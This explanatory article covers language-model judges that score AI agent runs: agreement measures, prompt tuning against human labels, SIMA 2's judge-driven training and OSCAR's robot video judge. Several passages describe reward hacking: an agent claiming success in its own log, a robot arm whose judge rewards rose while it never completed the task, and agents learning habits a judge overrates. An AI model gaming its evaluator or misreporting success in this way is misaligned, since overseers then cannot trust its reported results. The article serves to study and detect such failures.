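# Judging agent behaviour with a language model whose prompt is tuned to human ratings

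## How a judge scores agent behaviour, and how its agreement with people is measured

A model judge is a large language model, often one that also accepts images, that scores a record of what an AI system did. Researchers who build agents (AI systems that act over many steps in a game, browser, phone or robot) use these judges to decide which attempts succeeded. A general-purpose model needs no extra training for this because it scores according to the instructions in its prompt. Researchers therefore adjust the prompt until the scores match those that people gave to a small sample of attempts. They then use the judge to score the rest, which may number in the thousands and which nobody will review.

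Using a language model as a judge dates from 2023. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) scored runs in a simulated household by asking a vision-language model questions such as whether the agent had successfully placed the cactus left of the sofa. They retrained the model on human labels rather than tuning its prompt. A few months later, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers and gave the approach its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge".

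### One run, from instruction to score

Suppose a household robot is told to "put the red mug on the top rack of the dishwasher and close the door". Over 90 seconds, its arm opens the door, pulls out the rack, fetches the mug, lays it on its side, pushes the rack back and swings the door up. The arm then stops, leaving the door unlatched and open by the width of a finger.

A trajectory is the full record of a run like this, including the robot's observations, its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. Here it consists of video from one camera across the room and another on the wrist, joint angles and gripper positions over time, and a text log with lines such as "place mug: done" and "close door: done". A simulator would also record the exact final state, including the angle of the door in degrees. In a real kitchen, that angle is recorded only if someone has fitted a sensor.

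In a 90-second run, the room camera alone produces 2,700 images at 30 frames a second, so researchers give the judge only a sample. In *OSCAR* (2026), a project on models that generate robot video, the judge got 32 evenly spaced frames. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) used 12, and *RoboJev* (2026), a model trained to judge robots, takes 10 frames plus the final frames from any additional cameras. Over 90 seconds, 32 frames lie about three seconds apart and 12 frames about eight. A glass that the arm knocks off the counter can fall and roll out of view between two frames. The last frame does show the dishwasher door, but from across the room the gap may be only a few pixels wide. A final frame from a second camera helps with this kind of outcome.

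The text log can also mislead a judge, because the robot's software may record "Close door: done" when the door is still open. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in assistants that operate simulated phone apps. Its judge receives the whole conversation, every tool call with its result, and all the images. It treats results from the environment as reliable but the agent's own statements as unproven. Without that rule, an agent could raise its score by claiming success.

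Everything the judge is told before it scores makes up the judging prompt. For the mug it might read:

> Task: put the red mug on the top rack of the dishwasher and close the door. You will see 32 frames in time order, then an action log. Score 1 only if the mug is on the top rack and the door is fully shut at the end. Otherwise score 0. The log may be wrong. Reply with one JSON object containing a reason and a score.

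The two sentences that fix the meaning of 1 and 0 are the rubric. A longer prompt might also contain exemplars, which are scored examples: the frames of an earlier run with the door ajar, say, followed by the score 0. The *OSCAR* prompt has much the same skeleton as the invented one, with the task, the frames in order, a rule that 1 requires full completion as described, and a demand for a single JSON object. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the general case in one line:

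E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, C is the surrounding context, ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability distribution over replies, and E is the resulting evaluation. Prompt tuning changes C but does not change P. Because P is a distribution, the same run can get different scores if it is judged twice, and a small change of wording can also shift the result.

The mug lies on its side, where it will not wash properly, and neither the instruction nor the rubric above covers this. One rater would fail the run for it, and another would not notice. Much of the work in tuning a judge is finding such gaps and deciding what the raters want.

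A judge can give its result in several forms. A pass-or-fail judge that detects the gap returns 0. A judge with a 0 to 100 scale might return 70 if the rubric defines partial credit, and researchers who need a verdict must then choose a threshold. A third kind of judge compares two runs and picks the better one, so the mug run would beat one in which the robot dropped the mug, although both failed. A judge that compares runs doesn't have to apply an absolute scale consistently, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 100 runs make 4,950 pairs. The verdict can also depend on the order of the candidates. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two deliberately similar chatbot answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, so they counted a win only if the answer won in both positions.

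A program has to extract the score from the judge's reply. A simple parser can't get a score from a sentence such as "the robot mostly succeeded", so prompts specify a fixed format. *RoboJev* avoids parsing by reading the probabilities the model assigns to two tokens, one for success and one for failure. Ma and colleagues split the verdict into five pass-or-fail criteria (task completion, instruction following, valid use of tools, no side effects, accurate information) and pass a run only if it meets all five.

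### Why a model does the scoring

Some tasks can be scored without a judge. A game has a built-in score, and a simulator can compare a door's angle with a limit. Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't work in realistic settings because it is hard to recover the state of the world from pixels, and it is often unclear what state would count as success. A check written for the dishwasher task would also be useless for a different instruction, such as "fold the towel".

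People can rate a run on any instruction without new code, but they are slow. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven robot-control models on a real arm in more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each. Running and evaluating them took over 20 hours, which limited the study to one attempt per model on each variant of each task. Runs on computers can be longer still. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) concerns desktop agents whose runs involve hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, and it cites the high cost of human review as the reason many projects have turned to model judges.

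*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that robotics groups use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, to filter training data, to rank control policies, and to signal when to retry, typically treating the verdicts as correct. The harm an error does depends on the use. In a data filter, a wrong pass puts a failed run into the next robot's training data, while a wrong fail only discards a good run, which matters little if there are plenty. In a retry system, a wrong fail may be the worse error, because the arm will reach again for a mug that is already in place.

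### Measures of agreement

Agreement is how closely the judge's scores match human scores on the same items. For pass-or-fail verdicts, every measure starts from four counts. Take a pass as the positive result. Then TP is the number of runs that both the judge and the people pass, TN the number that both fail, FP the number that the judge passes and the people fail, and FN the number that the judge fails and the people pass. With N runs in all:

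- accuracy = (TP + TN) / N, the share of runs with matching verdicts;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the judge's passes that people also passed;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people's passes that the judge also passed;
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people's fails that the judge also failed.

Ma and colleagues publish all four counts for a sample of 100 runs: TP = 32, FN = 12, FP = 2 and TN = 54. Accuracy is therefore 86%, precision 94% (32/34), recall 73% (32/44) and specificity 96% (54/56). This judge is strict enough that its passes are nearly always right, but it misses more than a quarter of the real successes, so success rates computed from its verdicts are too low. The team chose it for its strictness over a judge with slightly higher accuracy (87%) that passed more failed runs. Some authors count failure as the positive result, so their "recall"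 is what we call specificity here.

Accuracy alone can be very misleading. Suppose people fail 80 of 100 runs, which is plausible for a hard task. A judge that fails every run, whatever the agent did, agrees with people 80% of the time. Its specificity is perfect, but its recall is zero and its precision is undefined because it passes no runs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

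κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, which equals accuracy. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of runs that people gave that label by the share that the judge gave it, then adding the products. For the judge that fails every run, Pe = (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8. Po is also 0.8, so the numerator is zero and κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative κ.

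A second invented judge passes 18 of the 20 successes and 18 of the 80 failures in the same 100 runs. Balanced accuracy in the table is the mean of recall and specificity. Navasardyan et al. and Du et al. both prefer this measure for pools with unequal numbers of successes and failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every run | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
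| Passes 18 of 20 successes and 18 of 80 failures | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but only one is useful. A real judge that resembles the useless one is the second judge used by Ma and colleagues, which checked whether the simulated user in each conversation had behaved plausibly. It agreed with a human annotator on 77% of 100 runs, but the annotator had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed every run would have scored 90%. Its kappa was 0.142, and it caught only 4 of the 10 failures.

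Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of runs that succeed, even when the judge does not change. If the second judge's recall stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.775, kappa is 0.68 when 50% of runs succeed, 0.52 when 20% do, and 0.23 when 5% do. Accuracy changes much less, from 84% to 80% to 78%. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports this effect. Its judge matched people on 89% of task verdicts over 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77, but kappa was lower on the individual rubric criteria at comparable accuracy.

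This makes verbal grades for kappa misleading. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out a widely used scale from 1977, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The invented judge would get three different grades on three pools of runs, even with the same prompt. Two kappas are comparable only when the pools have similar shares of successes. If a paper prints all four counts, readers can calculate every other measure.

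Scores from 0 to 100 need different tools. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score j and the human score h over n runs:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |j − h|

Rank correlation ignores the distances and compares only the order. Spearman's version ranks the runs by each set of scores, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each run and, if there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

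Kendall's tau compares how two raters order the same runs. It is the share of pairs of runs that they order alike minus the share that they order differently, so it ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

Suppose people score five runs 10, 30, 50, 60 and 80, and the judge scores them 30, 50, 70, 80 and 100. Both put the runs in the same order, so ρ = 1, but every judge score is 20 points too high. With a pass mark of 70, people pass one run and the judge passes three. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that correlation shows association, so two raters can be perfectly correlated even when one's scores are systematically offset. Such a judge would be useful for ranking two robots but not for reporting how often either succeeds. For short scales such as 1 to 5, James describes weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

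### How far people agree with each other

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree on the same runs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students rated each phone-agent run after reviewing its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and they could also play back the video. Pairs of raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 88.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues used three annotators, who agreed in 89.3% of pairwise comparisons, with a mean kappa of 0.782. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the kappa between annotators and a reviewer who had not yet seen their answers ranged from 0.847 to 0.987, depending on which aspect of a step they were rating.

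Agreement is lower on finer scales and vaguer questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) had pairs of trained annotators rate Korean chatbot answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. They chose the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by one point a further 30.7%. That implies a mean absolute error between two people of at least 0.65 points, so a judge with an error of 0.7 on such a scale would be doing about as well as a person. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge matched the most common label more often when the people agreed more with each other, reaching 93% on two-way labels where all five agreed. That study used conversations, but the same applies to trajectories, so testing a judge only on clear-cut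 runs will overstate its agreement with people.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human-human agreement is a reference point, not the ceiling that many papers treat it as. Suppose three raters each give the right verdict on 90% of runs and make their mistakes independently. Two of them match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of runs. Their majority vote is right on 97.2% of runs, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same run. A judge that was always right would match a single rater on 90% of runs and the majority on 97%. Even a judge no better than one of the raters would match the majority on about 88%, because the majority label contains less noise than any one person's.

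Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same thing by simulation. They created two noisy annotators and trained a simple statistical model on labels from both. The annotators had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other, while the model had a kappa of about 0.35 with them, because it always chose the more probable label and each annotator in effect chose at random, weighted by probability. When the model lacked information that the annotators used, its advantage could disappear. Zheng and colleagues found a similar result with real judgements of chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

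The claim that "the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other" is therefore weaker than it sounds if the judge was compared with a majority vote and the people with one another. Ma and colleagues compare their judge's kappa of 0.709 against the majority with the annotators' 0.782 and describe it as close to the ceiling. Under the same assumption of independent mistakes, annotators who match each other on 89.3% of runs are each right on about 94%, and a fourth such annotator would match the majority on about 93.5%, compared with the judge's 86%. The 93.5% is only a rough figure because real raters tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous runs, but the gap is wider than it appears from the two kappas.

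A fairer comparison measures both the judge and a single person against the pooled verdict. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this for judges of text. It draws single-person responses 1,000 times, averages their agreement with the pooled response, and presents the result as an estimated upper bound that models may sometimes exceed. In the example of the three raters, one person matches a majority that includes their own vote on 91% of runs, while a perfect judge would match it on 97%.

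All such comparisons assume that the people and the judge had the same evidence. Ma and colleagues gave their annotators the same information as the judge and hid the judge's verdicts from them. People can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *AutoRefine*, a study of judges for computer code, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) asked two teams of engineers to review code changes, seeing only each change and its description. Of these changes, 25 had failed hidden tests for reasons a separate model could not find in the code. One team did not mark 23 of the 25 as incorrect, and the other did not mark 22. If those verdicts had been the reference labels, a judge could have matched them closely and still missed nearly every fault.

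### The tuning loop

Whoever revises the prompt, and by whatever method, the procedure has the same five steps.

1. Label. People score a sample of trajectories, preferably with more than one person on each and without sight of the judge's scores.
2. Split. The researchers divide the labelled trajectories into a tuning set, which they may use freely to write and choose the prompt, and a held-out set, which plays no part in either.
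3. Score. The judge scores the tuning set with the current prompt, and a program computes the agreement.
4. Revise. A person or another language model studies the runs on which the judge and the people differ and edits the prompt. Then step 3 begins again, until agreement stops rising or the budget runs out.
5. Test once. The judge scores the held-out set with the final prompt, and the researchers report that agreement.

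In the mug example, step 3 might show that the judge passed the run with the reason "the door is up", while people had failed it. The reviser then adds a sentence saying that a door counts as shut only if no gap shows along its edge. In the next round, the judge correctly fails the mug run, but it might also fail two good runs in which a shadow falls along the edge of the door. Because each edit can cause errors on other runs, the judge has to rescore the whole tuning set after every change.

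Shahidi and colleagues ran the loop on a judge that decides whether an agent's code change is correct. Their labels came from running tests rather than from human raters, but the loop works the same way. They split 297 changes into 127 for training, 85 for validation and 85 for a final test. The disagreements came from the training items, and the validation items were used to choose which version of the prompt to keep, so both belong to the tuning set in the sense used here. A language model read each disagreement and proposed edits to the prompt. It had to pair every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one, which stopped the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. A second call applied the edits within a length limit. The loop ran for at most five rounds.

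They measured agreement with Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa that computes chance agreement from the judge's verdicts and the labels pooled together. On the test items, pi rose from 0.36 with the original prompt to 0.60 with the tuned one. Moving the pass mark on the judge's weighted score could account for part of the gain, so they also used the test labels to choose the best pass mark for the original prompt. This raised pi only to 0.42, which suggests that most of the gain came from the new wording. However, the test set contained just 13 failures, so chance alone could change the result considerably.

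Keeping all runs of one task, or from one room, on the same side of the split prevents near-duplicates from inflating the held-out score. Ten runs of the dishwasher task in the same kitchen are nearly identical, so if five land on each side, a prompt that has only learned the quirks of that kitchen will score well on the held-out set. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which tested judges of text, similarly kept all items from one source article or conversation on the same side, and extracted the human labels for the evaluation items only after sealing the final list. It also illustrates why step 1 is necessary. When a model clarified the rubric without any human labels, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

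In step 5, the researchers test the prompt on the held-out runs only once. If they dislike the result, revise the prompt and test again, those runs have helped to choose the prompt and now belong to the tuning set. Reporting the best of several such attempts overstates the judge's quality, an error called selection bias.

Agreement measured on a held-out set applies only to runs like those in the set, even if the set was never used for tuning. Shahidi and colleagues retuned the judge of a second coding agent after the agent's workflow had changed. On 17 fresh changes from the current workflow, pi rose from 0.16 with the old prompt to 0.51 with the new one. On 16 changes from the earlier workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. Such a difference between the items used for tuning or checking and the items the judge later scores is called distribution shift. A new version of a coding agent causes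 it, and so does moving a robot to a new kitchen or giving it a new gripper.

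## SIMA 2: a rubric fitted to human preferences and used to train a game-playing agent

An agent that trains on a judge's scores changes with every round, so the judge soon has to score runs unlike the ones its developers used to tune the prompt. Google DeepMind built such a system around SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games. The company announced the agent in November 2025, and *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gave the technical details a month later. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), an August 2026 review of the company's work on games, still described the same version.

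SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, that the team trained further, largely on recordings of people playing. It sees the screen as a stream of images and writes text that a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. It gets no information from inside the game, such as the player's coordinates. A user can type any request, from opening the map to finding the house the colour of a ripe tomato.

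### Scoring tasks without a final boss

Some goals in games need no judge because a clear event marks success. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents were given a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. They controlled their players through code, not from the screen, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Few requests to a general game-playing agent end in such a clear event.

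The SIMA Team judged success in three ways, depending on the game and the task. In research environments, a program read the true state of the world, such as whether a cube had left the ground. Commercial games generally gave no access to that state, so the team wrote programs that looked for on-screen text, pixel colours or particular key presses. For some tasks, the text had to stay on screen for several seconds, so that an agent couldn't pass by briefly opening the right menu by accident. Human raters judged success from videos for tasks that neither kind of program could easily check.

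The programs for commercial games can detect only what shows up in those signals. A pop-up may appear when the player picks up wood, but probably not when the player moves closer to the rain collector, one of the tasks the team later used.

The team collected five independent ratings for each video because raters do not always agree on whether a task succeeded. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority of five is right on 99.1% of videos when each rater is right on 90%, and on 94.2% when each is right on 80%. The team does not report how often the five agreed or how it combined their verdicts.

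On these programmed and human evaluations, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on. No model judge contributed to that result, and the agent's ordinary reinforcement learning didn't depend on one either, because its tasks came with a verification program. The agent uses the judge when it has to keep learning in a new world, where nobody has supplied demonstrations or written a reward for each task.

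### The self-improvement loop

The main trial took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had kept out of the agent's training. The loop uses the agent and two prompted Gemini models, a task setter and a judge.

The task setter proposes a task the agent can probably do from its current position, such as "extinguish the campfire". The agent tries it, and the judge scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The judge's rubric covers several aspects of the run, including completion and directedness (avoiding unnecessary actions). The team trains the next version of the agent on the stored runs and their scores, and the loop starts again. The task setter can also use the judge's results to give the agent more practice at its weaker skills. An error by the judge can therefore affect both which tasks the agent practises and what it learns from them.

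The team counts a score of 50 or more as a success. It does not say whether the agent trains only on successes or on all runs weighted by their scores. If the agent trains only on successes, it would learn from a failed run that scores 52 but not from a good run that scores 48. With weighting, the two runs would count almost equally.

People still influence the agent's training through the rubric, although Google DeepMind's November announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes the agent as improving "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". The SIMA Team calibrated the judging prompt's scores to human preference pairs over a small dataset of trajectories. For each pair, a person compared two runs of the same task and chose the more successful one.

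That is nearly everything the team discloses about the tuning. It does not report:

- how many pairs it used, or how many people compared each pair;
- whether a person or a program revised the prompt;
- how often the final scores agreed with the human preferences;
- any test on held-out pairs;
- the text of the prompt, or which Gemini model read it.

The appendices do not provide this missing information. They cover the agent's skill categories, demonstrations in which a larger Gemini model directs the agent, and more pictures from ASKA.

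It is also unclear whether the raters compared runs by human players or by agents. The team writes that its human judgements typically covered sessions in which people attempted set tasks. If the calibration pairs came from those sessions, the team tuned the prompt on human play and then applied it to an agent that fails differently. In the team's comparison, people more often ran out of time and agents more often explored badly.

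### Why preference pairs do not fix a pass mark

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at extinguishing the campfire, and three candidate prompts score them as follows.

| Run | What happens | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes to the fire and puts it out | 90 | 95 | 70 |
| B | Wanders about, then puts it out | 65 | 80 | 45 |
| C | Goes to the fire but leaves it burning | 35 | 60 | 25 |
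| D | Walks away from the fire | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| | Runs with 50 or more | A, B | A, B, C | A |

People prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, and their choices are consistent across all six pairs. Every prompt matches all six preferences, so the preferences can't be used to choose between the prompts. But with a pass mark of 50, only Prompt 1 gives the right verdicts. Prompt 2 passes a run in which the fire is still burning, and Prompt 3 fails a run in which the agent put the fire out.

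More pairs would not help. Let s be the judge's score and f any function that always increases with s. Then

s(A) > s(B) exactly when f(s(A)) > f(s(B)),

so s and f(s) match exactly the same preferences, however many pairs people supply. The number of runs that reach 50 can still be anything from none to all of them, depending on f. Statistical models that also use the strength of preferences narrow the choice but leave the overall level free. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference s(A) − s(B), and adding 20 points to every score changes no difference.

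Pass-or-fail labels narrow down where the pass mark should be. If people say B succeeded and C failed, the pass mark must be above C's score and no higher than B's. For Prompt 1, that means above 35 and up to 65; for Prompt 2, above 60 and up to 80; and for Prompt 3, above 25 and up to 45. The SIMA Team collected pass-or-fail ratings for some runs but does not say it used them to choose 50 as the pass mark. The rubric may define 50 in words, for instance by reserving higher scores for completed tasks, but preference pairs alone would not show whether the judge followed that definition.

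Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a similar loop for a robot arm. They labelled each real run a success or a failure and trained a vision-language model on those labels to judge runs. The model passed a run only if its probability for the word "yes" exceeded a threshold, which they could raise to make the judging stricter. They report that the threshold substantially reduced the number of failed runs that passed.

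SIMA 2's preference pairs also contain no information about how scores on different tasks relate, because people compared two runs of the same instruction. A judge could score every menu task 20 points higher than every navigation task without contradicting any preference. The average score over a set of tasks and the number of tasks above 50 both depend on a given score meaning the same thing on each task.

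In practice too, a judge can rank replies well but be slightly off on their absolute scores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of harmful replies from language models, had its three authors rate 150 replies from 1 to 5. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.831 between the judge and people, against 0.822 between one person and the other two. On Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in level, the judge scored slightly lower, at 0.786 against 0.807. The study therefore relies on the judge for changes during training and not for absolute levels.

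### Scores in ASKA and in generated worlds

To isolate the effect of practice, the SIMA Team first ran the loop in ASKA without the task setter, on a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries, opening the menu of a workshop hut and going to sleep in a shelter. At first the agent scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of reference runs by people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

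The same judge produced all of these scores, including those for the human runs. The human runs help with the arbitrary pass mark because they show what experienced players score. The comparison is still unfair, because the agent had trained on this judge's scores and the people had not. The rubric also rewards directedness, so a player who looks around before completing a task can lose points. Under Prompt 1 in the table, an agent that replaced every run like B with one like A would gain 25 points for each run replaced, without completing any more tasks.

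The team then moved to Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable world from a text description or an image. Google DeepMind has since replaced Genie 3 with a newer version, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced in October 2026. The agent trained in Genie 3's urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team also tested it in natural scenes that it had not trained in, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and it beat the original agent on most of these tasks.

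The natural scenes were new to the agent, but the judge and its rubric were the same, which limits what the test can show. If the judge tends to give high scores whenever the target fills the middle of the screen, an agent that learned to frame targets that way in the candy store can do the same in the forest. Better scores on new tasks could therefore come from better navigation, from a habit the judge overrates, or from both.

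### The same judge as reward and measure

Training an agent on the runs a judge passes can widen the gap between measured and real success. Suppose the agent at first puts out the fire in 20% of runs, and in another 10% it stops beside the fire and the judge wrongly passes it. If the next version of the agent copies the passed runs perfectly, the judge passes all of its runs, but it puts out the fire in only two thirds of them. Measured success has risen from 30% to 100%, while real success has risen from 20% to 67%.

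The outcome is worse on a task the agent never completes at first. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of the agent's initial runs, the same training raises measured success from 10% to 100% while real success stays at zero.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues observed this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where they trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only rewards from a vision-language judge. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the simulator's record of the true outcome showed that the arm never completed the task. Gemini models make the kind of mistake that leads to rising rewards without success. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a version of Gemini built for robotics giving full marks to an arm that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

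Gumbsch and colleagues responded by tuning the judge's prompt, using three demonstrations per task in simulation. They cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so one successful run yields many examples of an unfinished task. A second model reads the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it raises

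O = specificity + 0.01 × recall.

Because recall has a small weight, a false pass lowers O far more than a missed success does. On a task in which the arm moves a can, the original instruction had a recall of 100% and a specificity of 73.9%, so O = 0.749. The tuned instruction had a recall of 68.8% and a specificity of 100%, so O = 1.007. An instruction that made the judge fail every clip would be useless, yet it would get 1.000, less than 0.01 below the tuned instruction. Because searches tend to get stuck on instructions that fail every clip, the researchers ran ten searches and kept the best result.

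These figures come from the clips that the researchers used for tuning, so selection bias may have inflated them. The next step provides better evidence, because the researchers trained robots with the tuned judge and measured real success without it. In simulation, success rates were up to 40% higher than with the original prompt. For a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 attempts.

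Researchers who have no record of the true outcome can still compare the judge's scores with those of a different judge. The examples here concern written answers, not trajectories, but the same problem arises when researchers train simulated social agents or phone agents on a judge's scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure that grades each test answer twice every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It is a warning sign if the training judge's score rises while the other judge's score falls. A judge that always scores ten points too high can't produce that pattern, because a constant error shifts the whole curve by the same amount.

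*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, a panel of three models from different companies, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The paper still does not treat the panel as ground truth. Different judges can miss the same things, and in video they may all miss something that happens between the frames they receive.

*Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of how much changing the judge can affect the measured improvement. In one experiment, the judge that had supplied the training reward measured an improvement of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an independent judge measured 0.023. The independent judge scored newly generated answers, so part of the difference may be chance.

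### Progress through ASKA's technology tree

The SIMA Team made one check that did not depend on the judge's scores. ASKA has a technology tree, in which a player must gather, craft or build each thing before the next becomes possible. The team ran the full loop with the task setter focused on skills that advance the game. A person then gave the resulting agent instructions, and the team recorded how far it got in an hour. It built a shelter, which took it much further along the tree than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

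This is good evidence that the loop taught the agent real skills, since an agent can't get a shelter by fooling a judge. But the team does not report how many attempts each agent made or whether the person giving instructions knew which agent was playing, and helpful instructions could take an agent further. The agent in this test had also trained with the task setter, whereas the rising ASKA scores come from an agent trained on the fixed list. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the fixed tasks scored above 50 that second agent had really completed.

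The team could have tested this with the programmed checks it had already written for ASKA, which it used to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1, or with its raters, who could give five verdicts on each video. It reports no results from either for the agents trained on the judge's scores.

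## Robot manipulation: video judges checked against human success labels

The SIMA Team did not publish how often its judge's verdicts matched people's, but several robotics groups have published such figures for judges of robot videos. *OSCAR*, from June 2026, is a useful example because it includes the full judging prompt and both of the judge's error rates, which are enough to work out how far to trust a single verdict.

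### OSCAR: a check on 100 real clips

The judge is a small part of OSCAR, which is mainly about a world model, a video generator that takes one image of a scene and a robot's movements and produces the video a camera might then record. This could make robot testing much cheaper, since nobody would have to supervise an arm or put the objects back after each attempt. The team tested the world model with seven policies (programs that control a robot) from RoboArena, a project in which people at seven institutions run policies on real arms and judge the results. They generated a video of each policy in each of 65 test sessions, 455 in all, and had GPT-5 judge them.

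GPT-5 receives the instruction and 32 frames, each 512 by 288 pixels. It does not receive the caption that guides the generator, so it has the same evidence as a human rater. It returns a pass-or-fail flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. The team reports a comparison with human ratings only for the flag.

For that comparison, the paper drew 100 real RoboArena videos that people had labelled, 50 as successes and 50 as failures. GPT-5 matched 78 of the labels, with a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90. These rates imply 33 true positives, 17 false negatives, 5 false positives and 45 true negatives, which gives a kappa of 0.56. The paper calls this a calibration but describes no resulting change to the prompt, so the videos served as a test set and not as a tuning set.

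Some of the 17 missed successes may come from a difference in standards. In one of the later tests, on the instruction "put the food on the plate", the arm reached the food and moved it. The human evaluator gave credit for partial progress, while GPT-5 marked the run as a failure, as its rubric required. If many disagreements are like this, rewording the rubric could help more than using a better model. But the two may also have disagreed here because the human watched the real run and GPT-5 watched the generated one.

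Other errors may come from the images. Navasardyan and colleagues note that a closed gripper may differ from an open one by a few dozen pixels in a wide shot. They had a model mark the region that decides the outcome, cropped the frames to it, and ran the same judge with the same prompt. On 100 RoboArena attempts, cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81, correcting 12 verdicts and turning 5 correct ones wrong. Across all their data sources, the gain was smaller, from 0.77 to 0.80.

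They also found that judges tend to assume success when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas OSCAR's judge is too strict. The direction of the errors depends on the model, the prompt and the runs, so researchers can't assume that their judge has the same error rates as someone else's.

### What a "success" verdict is worth

Precision, the share of passes that are right, depends on how many runs really succeed. If p is that share, known as the base rate, then

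precision = recall × p / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

On the balanced clips, GPT-5 passed 33 successes and 5 failures, so a "success" verdict was right 87% of the time. If only 20 of 100 runs succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would pass 13.2 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures, and a "success" verdict would be right only 62% of the time. If researchers used those verdicts to select training data, 38% of the selected runs would be failures.

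| Runs that really succeed | Runs the judge passes | "Success" verdicts that are right | "Failure" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 87% | 73% |
| 20% | 21% | 62% | 91% |
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 98% |

Base rates vary this much within OSCAR's own tests. On the real robot, five of the seven policies put the food on the plate, but only one moved the bread to the plate. At those base rates, a "success" verdict would be right 94% of the time for the food and 52% of the time for the bread.

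The precision on hard tasks also depends heavily on the number of false passes in the check, which was five. At a base rate of 20%, precision would be 80% with two false passes and 51% with eight.

The judge's errors also distort the overall success rate. The share of runs it passes is

q = 0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p.

*OSCAR* concludes that its judge under-reports success, which is true only for policies that succeed more than about 23% of the time. Below that, false passes outnumber missed successes, and a policy that succeeds in 5% of runs would appear to succeed in 13%. The judge also makes policies look more alike: true success rates of 60% and 40% would be measured as 44% and 32%. A researcher who trusts the two error rates can correct the measured rate by solving the equation for p.

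### From real videos to generated ones

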